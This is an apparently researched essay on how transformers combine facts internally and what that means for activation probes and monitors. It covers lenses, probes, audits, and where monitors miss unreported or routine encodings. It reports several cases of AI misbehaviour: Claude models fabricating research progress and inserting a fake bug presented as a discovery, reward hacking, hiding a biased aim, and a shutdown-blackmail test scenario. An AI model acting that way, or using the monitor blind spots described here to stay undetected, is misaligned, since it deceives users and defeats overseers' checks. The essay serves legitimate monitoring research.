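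Zhang and colleagues also show why learning a fact on its own doesn't put it in the upper layers. The model has computed the answer to a single-fact question by layer 5, and a fixed linear map predicts the final vector from the layer 5 vector almost perfectly, so the upper layers only have to pass the answer on. Preventing the relation's position from attending to the entity in layers 6 to 8 hardly reduced accuracy on single facts, but blocking the corresponding link in two-step questions reduced it to almost zero.

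How the model encodes the bridge entity still matters for the combinations that work. The researchers replaced the bridge entity's layer 5 vector with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, so the model was encoding the same entity differently depending on which fact led to it. Later the vectors became interchangeable, first for ordinary facts and then for reserved ones. Accuracy on the matching two-step questions rose at about the same times.

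### Training on intermediate representations

If the upper layers lack the reserved facts, one remedy is to train them on those facts in the form they would need. Zhang and colleagues collected the model's layer 5 vectors for entities and relations. For each reserved fact, they fed the matching pair of vectors into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the answer. This training included no two-step questions about reserved facts, but accuracy on such questions rose substantially. The extra training took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training.

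In another experiment, they trained the upper four layers on all the facts, using the words' input embeddings instead of the layer 5 vectors. The model then answered nearly all questions whose first fact was ordinary and whose second was reserved, but only about 4 percent of those where both facts were reserved.

I think that contrast is the clearest sign of a format problem in these experiments, because the upper layers had learned the reserved second facts in both cases.

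The bridge entity must have been in a form the second step could use when it came from an ordinary fact, but not when it came from a reserved one. The researchers suspected that training the upper layers on the same facts in two different forms caused interference. When they trained the lower and upper layers separately on the facts, accuracy with two reserved facts rose to 15 percent.

### Running the same layers twice

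A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper four layers of their model the same weights as the lower four, so the second pass can look up any fact that the first pass can. The shared weights also push the model to encode an internal result like an input token, because the same components have to read both.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Upper layers also trained on token vectors | Looped model |
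|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Ordinary | Over 80% | About 6% | 97% |
| Ordinary | Reserved | Almost 0% | Nearly 100% | 97% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Almost 0% | About 4% | 84% |

The looped model's exact figures are uncertain because an appendix gives 80 percent for the first row and 60 percent for the last. On Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, a looped GPT-style model reached 79 percent when only the second fact was reserved and 66 percent when both were.

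The researchers compared the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with the vector the same entity has after layer 1 when it is an input token. In the looped model, the cosine between them was 0.81. In the standard model, it was −0.003, so the vectors were nearly perpendicular, even though the logit lens assigned the bridge entity a high probability at layer 5. A result can therefore be easy to decode as an output while its vector is very different from the one for the same word as an input.

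These cosines, like others between distant layers, are weak evidence by themselves. A more informative test would have inserted the standard model's layer 5 vector into one of its lower layers, which do store the reserved facts. Looping changes both the available facts and the format, so we can't tell from its success which change mattered more. Looping also doesn't guarantee that a model can reason with facts it learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that grokked transformers with shared weights may not generalize to new facts as expected.

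### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, attribute the failure to format. In their main experiments, the training data contained no two-step questions. In the example above, this means the model was trained only on "Tom, mother → Ruth" and "Ruth, employer → Lego", for many such families. To test whether the model's internal representation of "Ruth" worked as an input, they took the vector at "mother" in the first sequence and inserted it at "Ruth" in the second. The model completely failed to give the right employer.

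This is close to the first experiment in the table of predictions, but it identifies a format problem only if the vector is inserted before the layers that store the employer. A vector inserted at its original depth could still arrive too late for those layers to use it.

To fix this, they added training examples, which they call the *identity bridge*, in which the model receives "Ruth" and has to output "Ruth". These are the only part of the training data in which the same word has to work as both input and output. With them, transformers of several designs answered nearly all the two-step questions in the simplest version of the task, where each person has only one relation that leads to a bridge entity.

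The explanation turns out to be less encouraging. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that adds up the vectors of its input tokens and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Let *W* be the table of scores that each input token gives to each possible output. For the two-step question, the score of "Lego" is

*W*(Tom, Lego) + *W*(mother, Lego) + *W*(employer, Lego).

The two relations contribute the same amounts for every person, so they can select employers as a category but not Lego in particular. Tom's row has to favour Lego, although no training example connects Tom to Lego.

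The identity bridge creates this connection indirectly. Ruth's row now has to give high scores to both "Ruth" and "Lego", and Tom's row has to give a high score to "Ruth". Gradient descent on this model tends to find tables with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which is smaller when rows share structure. The table with the smallest norm therefore raises the score for "Lego" somewhat in Tom's row too. Lin and colleagues prove that, for the simplest version of the task and with enough entities, the correct answer then scores highest on every two-step question. They also prove that it never scores highest without the identity bridge.

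This model answers correctly, but it cannot use Ruth as a key because it has no second layer in which to look anything up. Answering two-step questions correctly is therefore not enough to show that a model has converted a value from its output format into a usable input.

Full transformers seem to use much the same shortcut. As the number of relations per person increased from one to nine, the accuracy of a standard GPT-2 model fell, as did the one-layer model's. Starting training from smaller weights, or penalizing large weights more strongly, restored much of the accuracy. In those models, the vectors for "Tom, mother" also moved towards the vectors for "Ruth", as expected if the models were learning to treat the two as equivalent. The evidence for this movement is only suggestive, because it includes two-dimensional plots of a few examples, which can distort distances.

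Pretrained models have practiced repeating words a lot, which may give them an identity bridge without extra training. But Lin and colleagues found signs of shortcuts in these models too. After fine-tuning on single facts, models that had learned to answer a two-step question also gave the answer more often when the prompt left out the middle step, as in "the novel was born in the city of".

### Moving a late result to an earlier layer

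In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the first experiment on pretrained models. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could still answer without "Imagine" or without "performer". They compared questions that the model answered correctly with ones that it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately.

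Patchscopes, the method used to find the bridge entity, inserts an activation into a second prompt, which contains a list of names with short descriptions, and lets the model continue the list. If the model writes "John Lennon", the activation encodes him in a form that the model can use. At the last token of the starting entity, such as "Imagine", Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly in early layers. It found the final answer several layers later, at the last token of the original prompt.

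The researchers then used *back-patching* to give the model another chance to use a late result. They recorded the vector at one position and layer, reran the same prompt, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position. For 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one pair of source and target layers led to the right answer. The early layers could evidently use many of these late vectors without conversion, which favours the wrong-layer explanation.

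The percentages probably overstate how often lateness is the problem, because a question counted as repaired if any layer pair worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 possible pairs. Back-patching vectors from unrelated prompts would show how often this produces the right answer by luck. The timing evidence is also mixed. Patchscopes found the bridge entity later in failed questions than in successful ones for four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

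Back-patching at the last token of the prompt worked about as well as back-patching at "Imagine". The vector at the last token contains the model's progress on the whole question, so moving it to an earlier layer gives the model more layers to finish the computation. This can correct an answer even if the model had identified the bridge entity early enough.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

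If models work through such questions in order, the bridge entity should appear before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four steps. They looked for the first bridge entity at the last token of the question's subject and for the answer at the last token of the prompt.

On two-step questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, as expected. In Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 4.6 and the answer around layer 10.1. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the order reversed, with the final answer at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the answer did not on average appear before the first bridge entity, although on three-step questions it appeared slightly before the second bridge entity.

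Individual questions vary widely around these averages. When both entities were readable in Llama 3, the answer became readable strictly first in 37 percent of two-step questions, 46 percent of three-step questions and 70 percent of four-step ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't simply complete one lookup after another. They propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. On this view, back-patching works because it makes the early layers more likely to recall the answer.

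A model does not necessarily rely on an answer that can be read out early. One experiment tested this by replacing individual activations with ones from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens had a stronger effect than disturbing the subject token. In Llama 3, where the reversal was clearest, disturbing those layers had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject token. Llama 3's early answers may therefore be associations that contribute little to its final choice.

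### Does a late reading mean a late computation?

Patchscopes can make a result seem to appear earlier than it does, because it runs the activation through further layers in the second prompt. If an early activation contains "Imagine" and "performer", those layers may compute "John Lennon" themselves. The same problem affects the early answers in Llama 3, where an activation could contain enough of the question for the second run to answer it.

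The logit lens tends to produce the opposite error. Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity in early layers where applying the unembedding directly didn't place it among the top words. A word that becomes readable through the unembedding at layer 20 may have been available to other components many layers earlier.

A study of how models infer family relations suggests how much this can vary. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories to complete, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth. Therefore ...", where the correct answer is "daughter". The stories supply all the facts, so the model only has to combine them.

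In all the pretrained models, the logit lens began to show family words with high probability roughly two thirds of the way through the layers. The depth was similar within each model family but differed markedly between model families, even though their architectures are much alike. Curth and colleagues suggest that differences in training keep some models' activations closer to the output's directions than others. If so, the depth at which a word becomes readable depends partly on the format of the model's activations, not only on when the model computes the word.

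They used activation patching to trace the information. They changed one relation in a story, restored the original activation at a single position and layer, and measured how far this brought back the original prediction. In longer stories, information about the changed relation spread to other positions earlier. So the models had begun combining the facts well before the lens could show a result.

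Fine-tuning separated the two measurements further. When the researchers updated only the attention matrices, family words became readable at about the same depth as before. When they updated the whole model, the words became readable much earlier, but the model combined the facts over more layers, so it evidently hadn't finished earlier.

The lens can also show a correct answer that the model does not output. On ten-step stories, the correct answer was the top token in the middle layers of Phi-4-reasoning in up to half of cases. At the last layer, it was the top token in only 10 percent of cases, and the top token was often a blank line to fill in. The researchers think this is partly because the model expects a different prompt format.

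Blocking attention gives better evidence of the layer at which a step happens than reading a word out of the model with a lens. In the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained, blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 shows directly that the second lookup needs the bridge entity there. For the pretrained models, the late lens readings alone don't show whether the first result arrived late or the lens couldn't read it sooner.

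### How well current models do

Small and medium-sized models remain poor at silent two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for a birth year. When one step was enough, every model scored at least 99 percent. When the question required two steps, most stayed near the 33 percent expected from guessing, and only the largest transformers reached about 50 percent. The prompt contains the facts, so a missing copy of them in the upper layers can't explain these failures.

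Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on where it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. This could be because facts from pretraining exist in more layers, or because familiar entities have a more consistent format.

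The largest models have improved a lot. Greenblatt asked questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required models to answer immediately (*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, 2026). The questions combine facts that rarely occur together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
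|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected. Newer models have since replaced all three and may well do better, although Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5 on this test.

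The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Without it, Gemini's two-step score was 46 percent and Opus 4's was 17 percent. If "Ruth" first appears at layer 40, only layers above 40 can use it, even at the filler tokens, so filler can't send a late result back to an early layer. The extra positions must help in some other way, perhaps by letting the model make several attempts at the first lookup in parallel.

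Another of Greenblatt's tests comes close to comparing stating a value with using it. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to add two recalled numbers, such as the age at which someone died and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, it gave the correct sum 85.7 percent of the time. It correctly named the element whose atomic number equals such a sum only 7.3 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89 percent on the sums and 36 percent on the elements. The two sets of questions weren't identical, but they drew on similar facts, and these models surely know the elements by number. Much of the time, then, a model that could have stated the sum couldn't use it to look up the element.

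That gap could arise because the model finishes the addition too late for the element lookup, or because it encodes the sum in a form suited to writing digits and not to recalling elements. Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt included a table of the possible facts for each step. With the question and tables repeated, it answered all two- and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75 percent of four-step ones. But this improvement doesn't show which problem caused the gap, because the tables address both. They make the facts available to every layer, and they let the model copy the first result from the prompt. A copied word may keep the form of an input token in a way that a recalled or calculated result does not.

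## What this means for probes and monitors

Suppose an engineer wants an alarm that goes off whenever a model treats its situation as a test. The engineer has to detect this from the model's activations, and every method for doing so works on only some encodings. If the model reasons with an encoding that the method can't read, the alarm won't go off.

### What each kind of reader depends on

Vocabulary lenses depend on the model's output, so they find read-out representations. Researchers have validated them mainly on intermediate results with short names, in tasks where swapping the name changes the answer. If a model encoded "this is a test" in a private channel between two components, a lens would miss it. The tuned lens would probably miss more, because it tends to skip intermediate results and show the final answer.

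A trained probe can find a private channel if its training texts include cases where the model uses that channel and the labels mark those cases correctly. But the easiest labels to collect come from the model's written output. An engineer who trains a probe on transcripts where the model writes "this looks like a test" will get a probe that detects the activations accompanying such sentences. That probe may not work on a model that behaves differently in tests and never mentions them. Even a perfect detector may rely on a direction that has little influence on behaviour, since directions that work for detection don't always work for steering.

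Other methods describe activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns it back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A description could therefore mention a value in a private channel, even one the model would never state.

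The weakness of this reward is that it depends on how much of the activation a description accounts for, not on whether the description covers the parts that later steps use. When Claude answered two-hop questions, the part of a concept's representation that most affected the answer made up only 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variance. A description could omit a part that small and still score well. The training also doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and Gurnee and colleagues warn in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that methods of this kind can produce details with no basis in the activation. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods.

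### Why a validation score can mislead

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model uses some variable in 100 episodes, flexibly in 60 and routinely in 40. A monitor catches 90 percent of the flexible uses and 5 percent of the routine ones, which is 54 + 2 = 56 episodes. Its *recall*, the share of real cases that it flags, is therefore 56 percent. But an engineer who validates the monitor only on cases where the model can report the variable will be testing flexible use, and will measure a recall of about 90 percent.

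If further training made the behaviour more habitual, so that 20 episodes involved flexible use and 80 were routine, recall would fall to 22 percent, but the validation score would still be 90 percent.

The 5 percent is the least certain of these invented figures. In the line-length experiment, the J-lens showed nothing during routine use, but in the language experiment it showed the language's name even in tasks that didn't depend on that name. A monitor might therefore catch many routine cases by reading a copy that the model isn't using.

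### What J-lens audits found

Anthropic has published the most extensive audits that use a lens. In one, an auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Claude ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at a position inside the fabricated results. Claude had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model.

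In another audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written any word related to deception.

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda says the prompt-injection explanation would not have come to mind on a first reading, and considers the case strong evidence that the lens is useful for generating hypotheses. Nanda thinks it is less useful for confirming them and expects many false positives. We can't tell how many from the case studies, because they don't report how often "fake" appears in innocent transcripts or how often the lens shows nothing relevant during comparable misbehaviour.

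Tests on models that researchers had trained to misbehave come closer to measuring this. One model had learned *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of its answers, but almost never at the start of a comparison model's answers. Another model had learned to please biased graders, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", while the logit lens showed neither word.

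These signals are useful for screening models, but they don't closely track the models' behavior. A preference for chocolate can hardly affect a multiplication, so "reward" and "bias" probably weren't inputs to that answer. In the reward-hacking model, the deception words were already present after training on documents describing such hacks, before reinforcement learning taught it to hack on coding tasks. An alarm based on these words would have flagged the right models, but it would have been wrong to conclude that each flagged answer resulted from deceptive reasoning.

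Gurnee and colleagues tested one causal claim in a staged scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", Claude mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

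The obvious explanation is that silently recognizing the test had kept Claude from attempting blackmail. Nanda suggests a more mundane one. Claude reasons in writing before it acts, and the edit makes it less likely to write that this is a test, which affects what it does next. Banning those words from the output might have had much the same effect. Nanda still expects the recognition itself to have some effect, since Claude didn't attempt blackmail even in the original runs where it never mentioned a test. A control that bans the words but leaves the activations alone would help separate the two explanations.

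Another experiment tested whether changing what a model tends to say also changes what it does. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts where an agent had planted a fake bug and had to summarize its progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

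Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection brought the trained model back to 0.22 and left the original model at 0.25. So the training seems to have worked largely through directions for words that the model didn't have to write. A second test, which used role-play prompts with hidden deceptive instructions, gave less clear evidence. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing a similar set of directions raised it only to 0.23 and also made the original model worse.

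Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens could be highly useful for monitoring, because it takes little compute to run and people can read its output directly. But they "do not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring J-space is sufficient, because it might miss well-practised misbehaviour or a plan whose main idea has no single-token name.

### Computation behind meaningless text

The case for reading activations is especially clear when a model reasons over filler tokens. Greenblatt found that a string of numbers between the question and the answer helps some models reason, but the text available to a monitor contains only the numbers. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tried to recover what two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute over such tokens. A typical prompt asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, then added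 a row of dots. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent.

Their method applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers. It subtracts the average reading over all examples to remove words that always appear, then adds up what remains across layers and positions. A second language model, the judge, receives the 50 highest-scoring tokens, without the question or the answer, and predicts the intermediate results. The best judge recovered them in 82 to 94 percent of the examples that the first model had answered correctly. Without a judge, the intermediate results were among the top two tokens of the relevant kind in 35 to 85 percent.

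On sums of two facts in DeepSeek, the judge recovered both numbers in 82 percent of examples, but in only 36 percent when the researchers left only the numbers in the list. When they kept the words and replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers in 39 percent, presumably because it saw "tungsten" and knew its atomic number. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge mostly chooses among candidates in the list, which fits the large drop, but some of its successes must come from its own knowledge.

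To check that the model uses what is stored at the dots, the researchers replaced the dots' attention keys and values with those from another question. On sums with one recalled fact and 100 dots, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and it became the output in 13 percent of cases. On sums of two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the lens often found the first number produced 93 percent of the full effect, while the other 41 positions contributed little.

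This experiment links the readable values to the positions the answer depends on, which is more than most probing studies do. But replacing all the keys and values at a position transfers every encoding stored there, so the experiment doesn't show that the model reads the number along the lens's direction. A coordinate swap at those 12 positions could test that.

The high recovery rates also come from favourable cases. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks that have named intermediate results and provide no incentive for concealment. They point out that their method would miss computation in directions that the unembedding doesn't read, and that changing lenses wouldn't solve the problem. On DeepSeek, the accuracy of a J-lens was within two points of the logit lens's.

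### Comparing activations with written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a monitor can compare the text with the activations. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this for three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. One task used two-hop questions, such as one that asks for the name of Hailey Bieber's husband's mother. They checked whether the written reasoning named the bridge entity, Justin Bieber, and whether a probe detected him in the activations. Across this and two other tasks, agreement between text and probe ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, where 1 is perfect.

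In the most common disagreement on the two-hop questions, the text included a bridge entity that the probe didn't find. This happened in 32 percent of questions for Llama 3.1, 43 percent for Qwen3 and 54 percent for Gemma 2. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models reached the answer by a shortcut and that the written steps don't reflect how they got there.

The probe's training data allow another explanation. The researchers trained it on single-fact questions, where the entity it has to find is the model's answer. In the two-hop question, Justin Bieber is the input to another lookup. If the model encodes him differently for that purpose, or stores him at another token, the probe misses him and the researchers record a shortcut. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.91 on held-out examples, but those scores don't rule this out if the held-out examples are single-fact questions too. The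 tuned lens, which the researchers used as a second readout method, isn't a good check on unstated intermediates either. The model must also encode the name by the time it writes it, so a negative result applies only to the positions the researchers examined.

Their labels for the other two tasks are much better for detecting use. In one, they added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions and measured how far it shifted the probability of the suggested answer. In the other, they changed a number in the model's written multiplication and checked whether the final sum changed to match. The probes learned to predict these effects. When the probe indicated that a hint had influenced the answer, the written reasoning included an acknowledgment of this in 29 percent of cases for Llama and 23 percent for Gemma.

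Hong and colleagues also used the probes as a reward to train models whose written reasoning agrees better with their activations. On the hint and two-hop tasks, the models mostly changed what they wrote, not how they computed the answer. This is desirable if the probe is right about the computation. If the probe reads the wrong encoding, the training teaches the model to write explanations that match the probe's mistake.

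### When correlation is enough

Companies already monitor activations and have growing reason to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

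Many deployed probes do a simpler task. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These probes read a middle layer that Gemini computes anyway. The best ones were about as accurate as asking a separate language model to judge the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

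A probe like this works as long as the activations it reads correlate with harmful requests in real traffic. It doesn't have to read the consumed representation, so it can detect a request for malware even if the direction it reads has no influence on Gemini's reply.

Such correlations shift. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that averaging over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the average is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same passage gives an average of −0.975 and the probe misses it. Taking the highest score, or the highest average over a short window, avoids this dilution. However, Kramár and colleagues report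 no significant reduction in the success of attackers who keep adjusting their prompts to evade the probe.

Reading activations has an advantage in speed. As *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains, a probe can score every token while the model is still writing, so the system can steer the model towards a safe response before it finishes. This is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model. Probing also doesn't solve the problem that legitimate security work and attacks often look alike.

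In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real time. Such a signal is enough for an alarm, but it wouldn't by itself show that the model recognizes what it is doing, because a probe can also pick up on circumstances in which hacking is common, such as an exposed answer key.

The difference matters when an investigator wants to know why a model acted. If a monitor shows "manipulation" while a model falsifies a score file, the investigator can report that the word's direction was active. To say that the model did this because it intended to manipulate someone, the investigator has to show that the decision depended on that direction. Without that evidence, a developer might train the signal away and leave the behaviour in place.

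### How to validate a monitor

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that how well many monitoring techniques work, and what their limits are, is poorly understood. Accuracy on held-out examples won't reveal the limits that matter here, because those examples usually resemble the training examples. Four further checks would reveal more.

**A monitor's test set should include cases where the model uses the variable but doesn't report it.** Evidence that the model used the variable has to come from somewhere other than the monitor. Hong and colleagues' hint test is a good template, since the model clearly used a hint if the hint shifted its answer. A tester can measure recall separately for cases where the model states the variable, cases where it needs the variable for another question, and routine cases such as line breaks. A single average wouldn't be very useful,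 because nobody knows how common each kind of case will be after deployment.

This testing mostly takes people's time, because every variable needs its own prompts and its own evidence that the model uses it. The samples also have to be fairly large, since a recall of 50 percent measured on 100 cases is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The bigger limit is that testers can't easily add or remove an intention to deceive, as they can with a hint. They can use models trained to misbehave as a substitute, but Nanda suspects that such training can make a model think about its narrow training topic all the time, which would make it unusually easy to catch.

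**A tester can edit the activations along the direction that the monitor reads.** The tester should say in advance what the edit should change and what it should leave alone, as Hu and colleagues recommend for interventions in general. It helps to compare the edit's effects with those of replacing the whole activation, at the same layers and positions, with one from a run where the variable has a different value.

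| Edit along the monitored direction | Replacing the whole activation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes as predicted | Behaviour changes as predicted | The monitor reads an encoding that the model uses |
| No effect | Behaviour changes as predicted | The model uses an encoding that the monitor misses, or the edit is too weak |
| No effect | No effect | The model doesn't depend on the variable there, or has another copy elsewhere |

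A success in the first row doesn't rule out a second encoding that matters in other situations. The second row is ambiguous because removing a J-lens vector often removes only part of the concept. Stronger edits compensate for this, but Nanda notes that they also amplify any error in the vector. Later components may also repair the damage. When the behaviour is rare, the tests require many runs, such as the 180 per condition in the blackmail scenario. They also require access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for Claude, Gemini or GPT.

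It helps to compare different kinds of reader, because two readers that miss the same cases help less than one might expect. Suppose the monitor from the invented example gets a partner with the same recall, 90 percent on flexible use and 5 percent on routine use, and the two make independent errors within each group. Together they catch 99 percent of the flexible episodes and just under 10 percent of the routine ones, or 63 percent overall. They would catch 81 percent if their errors were independent across all episodes. A lens and a probe trained on the model's own statements could easily miss the same cases. A probe trained on evidence of use would be a better partner for the lens.

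The methods need very different amounts of compute and data. Nanda's team fitted a J-lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, using only four passages. A probe takes little compute to run but needs labelled data for each variable. Methods that produce written descriptions require training two more copies of a large model, then generating text for every activation someone wants to read. When methods disagree, finding out why also takes work. When Anthropic gave an automated auditor different tools, the J-lens did about as well as written descriptions in some settings but much worse at detecting reward hacking. Nanda couldn't tell whether the lens, the auditor or the labels caused the poor result.

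**A monitor's silence is weak evidence.** Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is using the variable, and the monitor gives false alarms 1 percent of the time. If recall really is 90 percent, silence lowers that chance to 1.1 percent. If recall is 56 percent, silence lowers it to 4.7 percent. If the investigator knows that any use would be routine, with a recall of 5 percent, silence barely changes the chance, lowering it to 9.6 percent.

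Acting on this costs money, because something else must examine the cases that the monitor doesn't flag. The internal system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has activation probes as its lowest layer, with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human responders above them. Kramár and colleagues tested a cheaper arrangement, in which a language model judges only the prompts for which the probe's score is inconclusive. The language model had to judge about 8 percent of all prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. But prompts that the probe scores very low get no further check, so a harmful request in an encoding that the probe can't detect gets through.

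Sending a random sample of unflagged cases to a slower reviewer would give some idea of how often this happens, but for rare problems the sample has to be very large. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the probe misses half of the harmful ones, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one miss.
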